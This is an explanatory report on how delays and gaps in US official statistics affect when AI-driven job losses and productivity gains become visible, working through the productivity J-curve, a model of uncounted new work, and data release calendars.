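# Delays in Measuring AI's Effects on Jobs and Productivity, and What They Do to Policy

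## Jobs, productivity and three kinds of delay

Governments and companies judge a new technology's economic effects largely from official statistics, such as monthly job counts, quarterly output estimates and yearly business surveys. These statistics describe the past, with different delays. The delays matter for artificial intelligence because AI can both eliminate jobs by taking over paid work and raise productivity, the amount people produce in an hour. If the job losses appear in the data well before the productivity gains, a government may set policy without taking the gains into account.

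Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that payroll statistics pick up job losses at existing firms promptly but jobs in new activities late, and so overstate displacement for years. Whether productivity gains also appear in the data later than job losses is a separate question.

AI use in the United States is already wide enough to make some effect plausible. About 24 percent of firms with employees used AI in October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 45 percent of employed adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Output per hour at businesses outside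 farming rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. These three figures do not show that AI use caused the rise in output per hour.

### Output, hours and productivity

Output is the value of what businesses produce, after subtracting what they buy from other businesses and removing price changes. Hours worked is the total time people spend producing it. Labour productivity is output divided by hours, so its growth follows from the growth of the other two:

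$$1+g_{\text{productivity}}=\frac{1+g_{\text{output}}}{1+g_{\text{hours}}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{productivity}}\approx g_{\text{output}}-g_{\text{hours}}$$

For small changes, productivity growth is approximately output growth minus growth in hours worked. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7 percent and hours grew 0.3 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth at 1.4 percent. (These are annualised rates, meaning the pace over a full year if the quarter's change continued.) In the fourth quarter of 2025, output grew 2.6 percent while hours fell 0.2 percent, so productivity grew 2.8 percent, faster than output (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

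A fall in hours worked automatically raises labour productivity if output holds up, whether the hours fell because of AI, a recession or a wave of retirements.

Labour productivity also rises when workers simply get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this: it is the output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) puts the same idea as output per unit of a composite input. In growth rates, with $\alpha$ for the share of income that goes to owners of capital:

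$$g_{\text{TFP}}=g_{\text{output}}-\alpha\,g_{\text{capital}}-(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{hours}}$$

Suppose output grows 3 percent, capital 4 percent and hours 1 percent, and $\alpha$ is 0.35. Labour productivity grows 2 percent, but TFP grows only 0.95 percent. The other 1.05 points come from the extra capital per hour. The distinction matters for AI because companies are building data centres very fast, and the added capital can raise labour productivity even if nobody has learned to do anything better.

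### Displacement and new work

A hypothetical company of 20 people sells booking software to dentists. Its staff work 800 hours a week and produce $100,000 of output, or $125 an hour. Five of them answer customers' support questions. The company buys an AI system that handles the routine questions, so it needs only two people to check the system's answers and deal with the hard cases, and it cuts the other three jobs. This is displacement, the loss of paid work because a machine or program now does the task.

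The dentists still pay the same subscriptions, so output stays at $100,000 while weekly hours fall to 680. Productivity rises to $147 an hour, a gain of almost 18 percent. (Subtracting growth rates would give 15, which is why the shortcut suits only small changes. The example also ignores the fee for the AI system, which lowers this company's output and raises its supplier's.)

Now suppose the founder notices that AI has also made programming cheaper, and starts on a version of the software for vets, a market that was previously too small to justify the cost. If the product succeeds, the company will hire people to sell and maintain it. Economists call this new work, meaning paid hours in tasks, products or firms that the technology made worthwhile. Esposito and Zhang, who similarly compare a support desk with a new software venture, point out that a founder with a working prototype still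 has to find customers, get approvals and make the product reliable. Until then, the founder does the work in the evenings, and it adds no job to any payroll.

If the vet product takes 18 months to need its first two employees, an economist would count three jobs lost after six months but a net loss of one after two years.

New kinds of work have employed many people in the past. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that roughly six in ten American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles had appeared only since 1940. In their own count of company records for 1982 to 1998, when computers spread through offices, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms as a group shrank. Not all of those jobs were new kinds of work, since a new restaurant employs ordinary cooks, but anyone who tracked only established companies would have missed the growth.

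### From purchase to published figure

Suppose the company buys its AI system in January 2026. An engineer spends three months connecting it to the company's records and testing it, and the three support workers leave at the start of April. Those three months are an economic lag, the time between adopting a technology and its effect on output or jobs. The economic lag for the vet product is far longer.

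The next delay is the publication lag, the time between the period a statistic describes and its first release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its monthly job count early in the following month, so the April loss could enter the national total in May. The bureau calculates productivity only by the quarter, and it released the first figures for April to June on August 6, which was 37 days after the quarter ended. The same event at one company therefore reaches the two headline statistics about three months apart, even though hours and output per hour changed on the same day.

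More detailed sources take longer. The National Academies report that a near-complete tally of US jobs comes out about six months late. Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the yearly survey of occupations, which could show a drop in support workers in particular, comes out in March or April of the following year. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has periodically asked firms about AI in detail. Its 2023 round covered 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in the fall of 2024.

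The recording lag is harder to see because no calendar lists it. It is the time during which an effect exists but the statistics do not count it, or count it under another heading. The invented company has several such lags. The statistics count its engineer's hours from January to March as ordinary work, but they do not count much of what those hours built (new procedures, trained staff) as output. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The dentists now get answers in a minute instead of a day but pay the same price, so measured real output does not change unless statisticians adjust for the better service. One of the three former employees goes freelance and drops out of the payroll count while still working full time.

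Recording lags can also hide displacement. If the company had kept all five support workers and not replaced the next three who left, three jobs would have disappeared without any layoffs to count. The monthly job count comes from a survey, and the bureau corrects it once a year against tax records in what it calls a benchmark revision.

### The hypothesis

The claim under test is this: for the same AI-caused change, the fall in jobs becomes visible in official data before the gain in output per hour does. Write $t_J$ for the release date of the first official figure in which the job loss stands out from ordinary variation, and $t_P$ for the matching date for output per hour. The timing gap is

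$$\text{timing gap}=t_P-t_J$$

and the hypothesis is that it is positive.

The booking-software company shows why this is less obvious than it sounds. When hours fall and output does not, productivity rises immediately by definition, so the release calendar produces a gap of only about three months. Anyone who expects a gap of years has to identify something that holds measured output down in the meantime or keeps the gain out of the record. The length of the gap matters at least as much as its sign, because a gap of a few weeks would satisfy the hypothesis but matter to almost nobody.

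Several findings would refute it:

- Output per hour rises visibly while employment holds steady, and the job losses come later. A company could do this by keeping its staff and serving more customers, then cutting jobs when sales level off.
- Both effects become visible in the same month, however late that month is. Long delays alone do not support the hypothesis.
- The first job counts miss the losses, and the corrected counts reveal them only after the productivity figures have already moved.

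Some evidence that looks relevant does not establish a timing gap. Job losses in customer support and a productivity gain from better oil drilling have different causes, so the time between them is not a timing gap. A job loss with no productivity gain so far does not establish one either, because $t_P$ does not exist yet and an observer cannot tell whether the gain is late or will never come.

### Seeing a change and attributing it

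All of this assumes that somebody can tell which changes AI caused. Goldschlag notes that the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate and the yearly occupation survey contain no questions about AI. Researchers instead use estimates of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and check whether jobs have fallen more in the exposed occupations. If they have, AI is only one of several possible explanations. For example, work-from-home policies are more common in many of the same occupations and could have caused the same fall.

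The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their employment, in a supplement to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had decreased it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. These surveys are the closest thing to an official record of AI as a cause of job changes, but the evidence is limited. The percentages count firms, so a shop that lets one person go counts as much as a bank that lets a thousand go. Goldschlag adds that the question gets harder to answer the longer a firm uses AI, because by then the firm has changed in many other ways.

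Productivity has the same problem. Workers' own estimates imply that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year before, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. If people had turned every newly saved hour into measured output, productivity growth over that year would have been a little over half a percentage point higher. That is an upper limit, since workers surely spent some of the saved time on other things. Meanwhile, yearly productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent in late 2025 to 2.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, even as AI use rose. That fall is larger than the possible gain from AI, so an effect of that size could be present without anyone being able to detect it in the total.

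In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find a clear recent pickup in productivity, but judge that it probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They find small and mixed effects on the labour market. Esposito and Zhang found no link between industries' exposure to language models and their job gains or losses through the first quarter of 2026. Their model predicts no visible link so early in the spread of AI, but they note that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

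### What the adoption figures count

Even a basic measure, the share of firms using AI, depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and bookkeeping. The share answering yes jumped from 10 to 17 percent, which Goldschlag attributes to the new wording. Most of the additional firms had presumably been using AI already.

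Answers to the old question had also begun to suggest a slowdown. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that growth in adoption slowed in the second quarter of 2025. That September, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same survey in which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling, as Willison (2026) recounts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. About 12 percent of companies with 250 or more employees were then using AI. Under the broader question, the share was around 30 percent by February 2026 and 40 percent by October. The two series cannot be compared directly, so nobody can say how much of the difference is growth.

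Under the new wording, the national share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 24.6 percent by early October. Because large firms use AI more, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the two shares at 32 percent and 18 percent around the end of 2025. The 45 percent figure for workers is higher still and comes from asking workers themselves, some of whom use AI without their employer knowing.

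In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording a second time, following an executive order. It now asks businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In Kent Applied's table, the share was 24.6 percent in the last survey under the old name, 24.2 percent in the first under the new one, and 25.0 percent in the next. The new name seems to have confused few people, though two surveys are limited evidence.

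## Why gains can be recorded after losses

Cutting hours raises output per hour immediately, so a productivity gain that takes years to appear suggests that official figures miss some of the output or some of the work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a new technology put effort into building things that statisticians do not count as output. Work can also be missed because, as Esposito and Zhang explain, much new work starts with founders and contractors, who are not on any payroll.

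Neither explanation was written to account for the timing gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not model job losses, and Esposito and Zhang compare job losses with job creation, not with productivity. Explaining the gap requires combining their accounts.

### Output that nobody counts

The statistics missed the new procedures and trained staff at the company that sells booking software to dentists. These were intangible investment, which is spending on software, training, data and reorganisation that builds lasting value. Official figures don't count much of this spending as investment.

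The algebra is in the working-paper version, where Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) start from the usual production function,

$$Y = A\,F(K,L)$$

in which $Y$ is output, $K$ is measured capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is TFP. They then add intangibles on both sides:

$$Y + \phi I_U = A^{*}F^{*}(K,U,L)$$

Here $I_U$ is firms' intangible investment this year, $\phi$ is its price, $U$ is the stock of intangibles they built in earlier years, and $A^{*}$ is true TFP. A new procedure is therefore an output in the year staff write it and an input in every year they use it.

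The derivation assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and competitive markets, so that each input earns exactly what it adds to output. Measured capital earns $r$ per unit, intangible capital earns $r_U$ and labour earns the wage $w$. For small changes, with $\phi$ fixed,

$$dY + \phi\,dI_U = F^{*}dA^{*} + r\,dK + w\,dL + r_U\,dU$$

A statistician who does not know about $U$ or $I_U$ takes the growth of $Y$, subtracts the contributions of $K$ and $L$, and calls the rest TFP growth. Doing the same to the equation above gives

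$$g_A = \frac{Y+\phi I_U}{Y}\,g_{A^{*}} + \frac{r_U\,dU-\phi\,dI_U}{Y}$$

Measured TFP growth is true growth, scaled up slightly, plus the return on whatever firms added to the intangible stock, minus the increase in uncounted investment. If $\eta$ is the share of uncounted investment in true output, $\phi I_U/(Y+\phi I_U)$, the error takes the form in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it:

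$$g_A-g_{A^{*}} = \eta\,(g_A-g_{I_U}) + (1-\eta)\,\frac{r_U U}{Y}\,g_U$$

Measured growth is too low when firms step up their uncounted investment, because $g_{I_U}$ is then large. It becomes too high once the intangible stock grows and starts to raise sales, because the accounts count the output from this unmeasured input as TFP.

### When the error changes sign

The error is zero when

$$\phi I_U\,(g_{I_U}-g_A) = r_U U\,g_U$$

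Because measured TFP growth is usually small, official figures understate growth roughly when this year's increase in uncounted investment is larger than the yearly return on the stock just added, and overstate it when the return is larger. With a new technology, the stock starts near zero and investment climbs quickly, so understatement tends to come first. This order rests on an economic argument, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the algebra alone does not guarantee any particular path over time.

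The size of the error depends on both how much uncounted investment there is and how fast it is growing, so even a large amount can cause little error if it grows steadily. For example, firms have done a great deal of research and development (R&D) for decades, at a fairly steady rate. R&D comes with plenty of uncounted investment, yet correcting for that investment lowered the 2017 level of TFP by only 1.6 percent.

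In practice there is a complication, because statisticians rarely observe what capital earns. They usually give capital whatever share of income is left after wages, and hidden investment distorts that share too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues handle this by assuming that the intangible stock grows as fast as measured capital, which gives

$$g_{A^{*}} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,(g_{I_U}-g_K)$$

In this version, official figures understate TFP growth only if the growth rate of uncounted investment exceeds that of the measured capital stock by more than measured TFP growth. Suppose uncounted investment is 2 percent of true output and grows 10 percent a year, while measured TFP grows 1 percent. If capital grows 4 percent, true TFP growth is 1.1 percent, so the official figure is slightly too low. If capital also grows 10 percent, true TFP growth is 0.98 percent, so the official figure is slightly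 too high. A boom in data-centre construction raises capital growth, so it weakens the J-curve in TFP and could reverse it.

### Five years at one firm

In this invented example, a firm's fixed staff and equipment produce output worth 100 a year. In years 1 to 3 only, the firm diverts 2 percent of its effort to reorganising around AI. Each unit of effort spent this way permanently raises annual output by 0.3, starting the following year. True TFP does not change, because the new intangible capital produces all the extra output.

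| Year | Uncounted investment | Intangible stock at start of year | Measured output | Measured output plus uncounted investment | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | −2.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 98.6 | 100.6 | +0.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 99.2 | 101.2 | +0.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 101.8 | 101.8 | +2.6% | 0% |
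| 5 | 0 | 6 | 101.8 | 101.8 | 0.0% | 0% |

Measured growth is too low in year 1 and too high in years 2, 3 and 4, but measured output stays below 100 until year 4. Most of the jump in year 4 comes from staff returning to their ordinary work, but an analyst with only the official figures could easily conclude that AI started raising output that year. If the firm never stopped reorganising, measured output would not pass 100 until year 5.

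Suppose the AI system also takes over tasks that used 1 percent of the firm's hours, and the firm cuts those hours at the start of year 1. Payroll records show the job losses that year. Measured output per hour, starting from 100, falls to 99.0 in year 1, then rises to 99.6 in year 2, 100.2 in year 3 and 102.8 in year 4. It passes its starting level two years after the cut, which is the kind of timing gap the hypothesis describes.

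That result depends on the cut in hours being small. If the firm had cut its hours by 3 percent, output per hour would have been 101.0 in year 1, and the gain would have appeared without delay. The break-even point is a 2 percent cut, the same as the share of effort diverted. The booking-software company cut its hours by 15 percent, far too much for a 2 percent diversion to hide the gain. So the J-curve can delay the productivity signal for years only where firms put more into reorganising than they save in hours. In those cases the job losses are also small, so they take longer to stand out from ordinary variation in payroll data.

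### How large the error was for computers

Hidden investment is hard to measure directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from companies' stock market values. When a company's market value exceeds the value of its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that accountants missed. Among listed American companies from 1962 to 2017, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated R&D with $1.51 to $2.84, depending on the regression's other controls.

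They had no comparable company records for computer hardware and software, so they assumed that each dollar of measured investment came with $9 of hidden investment, for a total of $10. Their guide was an older estimate that put the total at about $12, with a standard error of $4. On that assumption, hardware-related hidden investment put true TFP 3.2 percent above the official level at the end of 2016, and software-related hidden investment put it more than 12.4 percent above at the start of 2017.

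Overall, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. This error in the level accumulated over decades, and the error in annual growth is much smaller. From 2005 to 2017, official TFP grew 0.40 percent a year and the adjusted series 0.71 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed $10. At $2 the hidden investment would be one-ninth as large, and they also publish results for $2, $3 and $5.

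The software error had not reversed in level by the end of the data, more than two decades after it began to build up. So the gains in a J-curve can be recorded too late to help a government that needs an answer within a few years.

One result counts in the method's favour because it went against the hopes of many economists, who wanted uncounted investment to explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Adjusting for that investment increased the estimated slowdown from 1.23 to 1.49 percentage points a year, because the statistics had missed even more growth in the late 1990s.

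### How large it might be for AI

The J-curve does not show how much hidden investment AI has brought. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough calculation for 2017. American output growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points a year from its rate before the 2008 recession, a shortfall worth $107 billion in that year's economy. Companies' measurable AI investment was between $26 billion and $39 billion. For AI to explain the whole shortfall, hidden investment would have had to be between 2.7 and 4.1 times the measurable amount, which they thought "not implausible" given the ratios for computers.

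Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* presents this as a finding that AI intangibles may have accounted for the 0.55 percent of lost output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how large the hidden investment would need to be to account for that loss, but they did not estimate how large it was. Their formula also sets a stricter condition than their calculation does. Measured growth falls by the *increase* in uncounted investment, so the full $107 billion would have had to be an increase over the previous year.

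More recent figures have the same problem. Esposito and Zhang cite US private AI investment of $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, an increase of $177 billion, or about 0.6 percent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. If every dollar came with one dollar of uncounted work, measured growth in 2025 was about 0.6 points too low. If every dollar came with nine, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed for computers, it was more than 5 points too low, which is very hard to believe. The model doesn't show which ratio is right. The investment total is also a poor guide to what ordinary firms spend on adopting AI, since it covers money put into AI companies.

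This leaves the J-curve open to abuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the more transformative a technology is, the more likely the statistics are to understate its early effects. Taken alone, that turns every weak productivity figure into evidence of a powerful technology. The idea earns its place only if the people who use it commit to something that could turn out false. There are at least three candidates:

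- **Where the dip occurs.** Firms that reorganise heavily around AI should first do worse on measured productivity than similar firms that do not, and later do better. Economists have looked for this pattern among American manufacturers.
- **When it ends.** Once growth in AI-related training, data work and redesign slows, measured productivity growth should exceed true growth. If that spending levels off and measured productivity stays flat for years, the J-curve was the wrong explanation.
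- **What investors pay.** Adopting firms should be worth more than their recorded assets. This is the weakest of the three, because if investors are overpaying for AI, the method counts their optimism as capital.

### New work before it reaches a payroll

In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI makes existing tasks cheaper and new products easier to start. Both changes begin on the same day, so any delay comes from what people must do next. The model divides labour into hired hours, which are paid employment, and founder effort, which is time people spend on their own projects without a wage.

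An existing firm gives a task to AI when computing plus human checking costs no more than having a person do it:

$$\frac{p_X k}{\gamma} + w v \le w$$

The task needs $k$ units of computing at price $p_X$, and $\gamma$ is how efficiently AI uses computing. The variable $v$ is the time needed to check AI's work on a task that would take a person one hour. Esposito and Zhang set it at 0.2 hours, or twelve minutes. If AI does a share $a$ of all tasks, a unit of product needs $1-(1-v)a$ hired hours. That is 0.84 hours at their starting point, where AI does 20 percent of tasks, and it would fall by almost a tenth, to 0.76, if the share rose to 30 percent.

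New products take longer. People start $E$ projects a year, $P$ is the number still unfinished and $M$ is the number of products in operation:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = E-(\nu+\omega)P, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \nu P-\delta M$$

In Esposito and Zhang's model, projects finish at rate $\nu$, founders abandon them at rate $\omega$, and finished products close at rate $\delta$. With their parameter values, a project spends an average of 4.8 years in development before it is launched or abandoned. If founders start an extra 100 projects a year, only seven or eight extra products are operating after the first year. Founders also bear 80 percent of development costs themselves, so development creates few paid hours of work.

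This slow start produces almost no job losses on its own. When existing firms can expand as soon as their costs fall, they sell more and keep most of their staff busy. In that case, a 50 percent improvement in computing efficiency, together with a 25 percent cut in the effort needed to start a project, lowers hired hours by only 0.07 percent. Hired hours fall much more when Esposito and Zhang add a second obstacle, which is that existing firms need time to find customers for extra output. In their main case, half of the adjustment takes about three and a half years, and the same sudden improvement lowers hired hours by 4.6 percent.

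The improvement has not been sudden, though. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hired hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, nearly four years in, and return to their starting level shortly before year 7. The speed of the spread matters most here: the fall would be 1.1 percent if the gain spread over two years and 0.07 percent if it spread over ten. Esposito and Zhang chose seven years to match the adoption of AI so far, and the dip would be deeper if adoption sped up.

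The recovery in hired hours is less certain than the dip. In the main case, they are 0.32 percent above their starting level by year 15. If people choose to work less as they get richer, to a degree economists consider quite reasonable, hours are still about 0.5 percent below that level in year 15. Wages and consumption rise in both cases.

### The net reinstatement ratio

To compare new work with lost work, Esposito and Zhang propose a net reinstatement ratio:

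$$\mathcal{R}_t = \frac{\text{paid hours in additional activities}}{\text{paid hours displaced from existing production}}$$

The ratio compares the paid hours used by new activities with the paid hours removed by automation, both measured from the same base year. A ratio above one means that new activities use more paid hours than automation removed. At the booking-software company, which cut three support jobs and later hired two people for its product for vets, the ratio is zero after six months and two-thirds after two years. It excludes the founder's evening work until someone pays for it.

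The denominator is the harder part to estimate, because displaced hours are hours that people would have worked. Esposito and Zhang's historical example shows how much the ratio depends on the way losses are counted. They estimate that new job titles accounted for work equal to 32.4 million full-time jobs in 2018. Occupations that shrank outright between 1990 and 2018 lost 11.1 million, which gives a ratio of 2.92. If the losses also include occupations that grew more slowly than total employment, they come to 29.6 million and the ratio falls to 1.09. Neither count isolates the jobs lost to automation.

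### What a recording delay does

The model so far describes what happens to paid hours. Esposito and Zhang then ask what a statistical system would record if it counted hours at existing products immediately but took time to pick up new work. They use an exponential delay. With $N$ for true hours in new activities and $m$ for the average delay in years, recorded hours are

$$N^{\text{rec}}(t) = \int_0^{\infty}\frac{1}{m}\,e^{-s/m}\,N(t-s)\,ds$$

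With an average delay of two years, payroll records include 63 percent of a new block of hours after two years and 86 percent after four. If new work grows steadily, recorded hours eventually fall short by about the average delay $m$ times the yearly growth, so the shortfall is largest when new work is growing fastest.

For the gain that spreads over seven years, Esposito and Zhang get these results:

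| Average recording delay | Largest fall in hired hours | Year of largest fall | Year hours return to their starting level | Hours in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true path) | 0.23% | 3.8 | 6.9 | +0.32% |
| 1 year | 0.60% | 3.8 | 7.7 | +0.27% |
| 2 years | 0.84% | 4.1 | 9.3 | +0.21% |
| 3 years | 0.99% | 4.3 | 11.7 | +0.13% |

The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. If hours per job stayed the same, the true fall would be about 370,000 jobs, but the recorded fall would be between about 960,000 and 1.6 million. Most of the recorded fall would come from people whose new work the payroll survey had not yet counted.

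The pattern changes with the assumptions. If existing firms cannot expand at all, a delay still makes the fall look much deeper (up to 2.0 percent, when the true fall is 0.59 percent) but barely changes the recorded recovery date. With a one-year delay, the recorded recovery comes half a year early. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, the recorded fall is almost exactly right, but the recorded recovery comes at year 7.2 to 14.2 instead of 3.1. A recording delay always distorts the record in these simulations, but nobody can say in advance whether it will mainly exaggerate the loss or mainly make the recovery appear late.

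### How much to trust the delay

Esposito and Zhang chose the average delay of one to three years rather than estimating it, and applied it to the simulated path afterwards. Estimating it would require following many projects from the first prototype to the first hire, including projects that fail.

An exponential delay also assumes that all new work eventually appears in payroll statistics, but some never will. A founder can run a profitable business alone for twenty years, and a contractor can stay a contractor. The model also assumes that payroll statistics record every displaced hour immediately. But freelance writers and programmers can lose work to AI too, and payroll statistics miss those losses just as they miss new freelancers' gains. If this happens on a large scale, recorded displacement is also too low, and the bias shrinks.

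Some evidence suggests that a lot of work happens outside payrolls. In 2024 the number of US businesses with no employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the new businesses are equivalent to about 1.3 million payroll jobs, by dividing their likely receipts by average pay. That estimate is generous, because receipts are sales before expenses and most of these businesses are part-time, as Esposito and Zhang note. The count also doesn't show why the number of businesses rose, so AI may have had little to do with it. The Census Bureau didn't publish the 2024 figures until September 29, 2026.

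Esposito and Zhang judge that payroll evidence cannot detect a fall of less than about 0.5 percent. The true dip of 0.23 percent is too small to detect, which fits the flat payrolls they found through early 2026, but a dip of 0.6 to 1.0 percent would be detectable. If the simulations are taken to start with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they roughly predict that the largest recorded fall will come around the end of 2026. Payrolls that stayed on trend through 2027 would suggest that the delay is short, that AI's effect is smaller than the model assumes, or that existing firms are expanding faster.

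Both authors list micro1 as an affiliation, and Esposito is its chief economist, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Esposito* profile. The company recruits engineers, doctors and writers as contractors to produce training data for AI laboratories, according to Dataconomy's *AI data startup micro1 raises 35 million at a 500 million valuation* (2025). The model treats this kind of work as new, and it does not show up in payrolls. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which both men wrote with the company's chief executive earlier in 2026, argues that demand for such work will last even as AI improves, and estimates its long-run share of labour at 5 to 7 percent.

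Esposito and Zhang's employer benefits if people believe that AI creates plenty of work that official figures leave out. That is a reason to check the assumptions, which others can do because the equations and settings are public. The employer's interest would matter most in the settings nobody has estimated, such as the recording delay, the effort needed to start a project and the speed at which projects finish. But Esposito and Zhang also report several things that do not help their employer. They say the payroll data fit "no effect" as well as they fit the model, and they estimate that contract work for AI training amounts to only tens of thousands of full-time jobs, which is small compared with total employment.

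### Both errors at once

The J-curve concerns output and the recording delay concerns jobs, so both can occur at once. A firm can spend a year on reorganisation that isn't counted as output while its former employees do freelance work whose hours aren't counted. The missing output makes measured output per hour too low, while the missing hours make it too high.

Suppose AI has truly raised output by 1.0 percent, and firms have put all of the increase into reorganisation that the statistics miss. Hired hours have truly fallen by 0.23 percent, and with a two-year recording delay they appear to have fallen by 0.84 percent. Measured output per hour then depends on which errors are present:

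| | Hours counted correctly | New work counted late |
|---|---|---|
| Output counted in full | +1.2% | +1.8% |
| Intangible investment left out | +0.2% | +0.8% |

With both errors, the official record shows flat output, 0.8 percent fewer hours and a 0.8 percent rise in productivity, about three-quarters of which comes from hours that the statistics miss. It looks like a technology that removes jobs and makes nothing new. In truth output is up and nearly everyone is still working. (The table overstates the effect of late-counted work somewhat, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate of self-employed people's hours when it calculates productivity.)

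The recording delay brings the first visible job loss forward, which lengthens the timing gap, but it also inflates measured productivity, which shortens the gap. Uncounted investment only delays the measured productivity gain. The hypothesis that displacement shows first is therefore strongest when firms' uncounted investment, as a share of output, is larger than the share of hours that the statistics miss. Nobody has measured either share for AI.

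Both errors eventually reverse, for unrelated reasons. Measured productivity starts to overshoot when growth in reorganisation spending slows, and payrolls start to catch up when growth in new work slows and founders hire. Anyone who takes the figures at face value in that period would credit the current year's technology, or the current government, with gains made several years earlier.

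## How soon each statistic can show a change

Even if statisticians counted every new job and every hour of reorganisation correctly, an effect of AI would take time to appear in official figures. An agency first has to publish a figure for the period, and then enough figures have to accumulate to distinguish the effect from the series' normal variation.

### The release calendar

The table covers the main US data series that economists check for effects of AI. Most entries come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), Beech's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) and Goldschlag. The productivity entries come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*.

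| Series | What it counts | Delay before release | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey (monthly) | Jobs on business and government payrolls, by industry | Under a month | Occupations, the self-employed |
| Household survey (monthly) | People in and out of work, by age and occupation | Under a month | AI use; too few people for narrow groups |
| Job openings and turnover (monthly) | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs, by industry | Some weeks after the payroll count | Occupations |
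| Tax-based job census (quarterly) | Nearly all payroll jobs, by industry | About six months | Occupations, the self-employed |
| Establishment job flows (quarterly) | Jobs gained and lost as workplaces open, grow, shrink and close | Longer than the census, which supplies the records | Occupations, businesses without employees |
| Linked wage records (quarterly) | Hires, departures and earnings, by age and industry | 4 to 6 months (Beech) or about 9 (Goldschlag) | Occupations, contractors |
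| Occupational employment (yearly) | Jobs and wages by occupation | The following March or April, from three years of pooled data | Sudden changes, the newest occupations |
| Productivity (quarterly) | Output per hour in broad sectors | Up to 40 days | Most separate industries |
| Industry productivity (yearly) | Output per hour in detailed industries | Months after the year ends, with later corrections | Changes within the year |
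| Annual Business Survey, AI questions (some years) | Firms using AI and the effects they report | Answers about two years old | Everything since |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (every two weeks) | Firms using AI | Under a month | How many jobs changed |

The more detailed series take longer to come out. Only the two business surveys at the bottom of the table record AI use. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that by the time surveys of AI use come out, both the technology and the labour market have often changed again.

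Industry productivity statistics could help show AI's effect on particular industries, such as software, but the bureau corrects its first estimates of detailed industries' output when the Census Bureau releases its yearly business surveys. The Census Bureau merged seven of those surveys into one in 2023, and by mid-2026 it had published only the 2023 results, according to Goldschlag.

Asking employers directly is quicker, but their answers capture only part of the effect. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from trade. Between 2004 and 2011, employers who made mass layoffs attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later studies comparing industries linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year in the same era. A factory that loses its customers to an importer has not moved any work abroad, so its owner would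 truthfully give a different reason for layoffs. Similarly, a translation agency that loses clients to AI may never adopt AI itself.

### Why occupations take longer than industries

A job's industry is what the employer produces, and its occupation is the kind of work the person does. The monthly payroll survey can be fast because employers only have to report how many people they paid, and the bureau already knows each employer's industry. Counting jobs by occupation requires employers to sort their staff into hundreds of categories. The bureau collects this information in a separate survey and combines three years of responses into each estimate.

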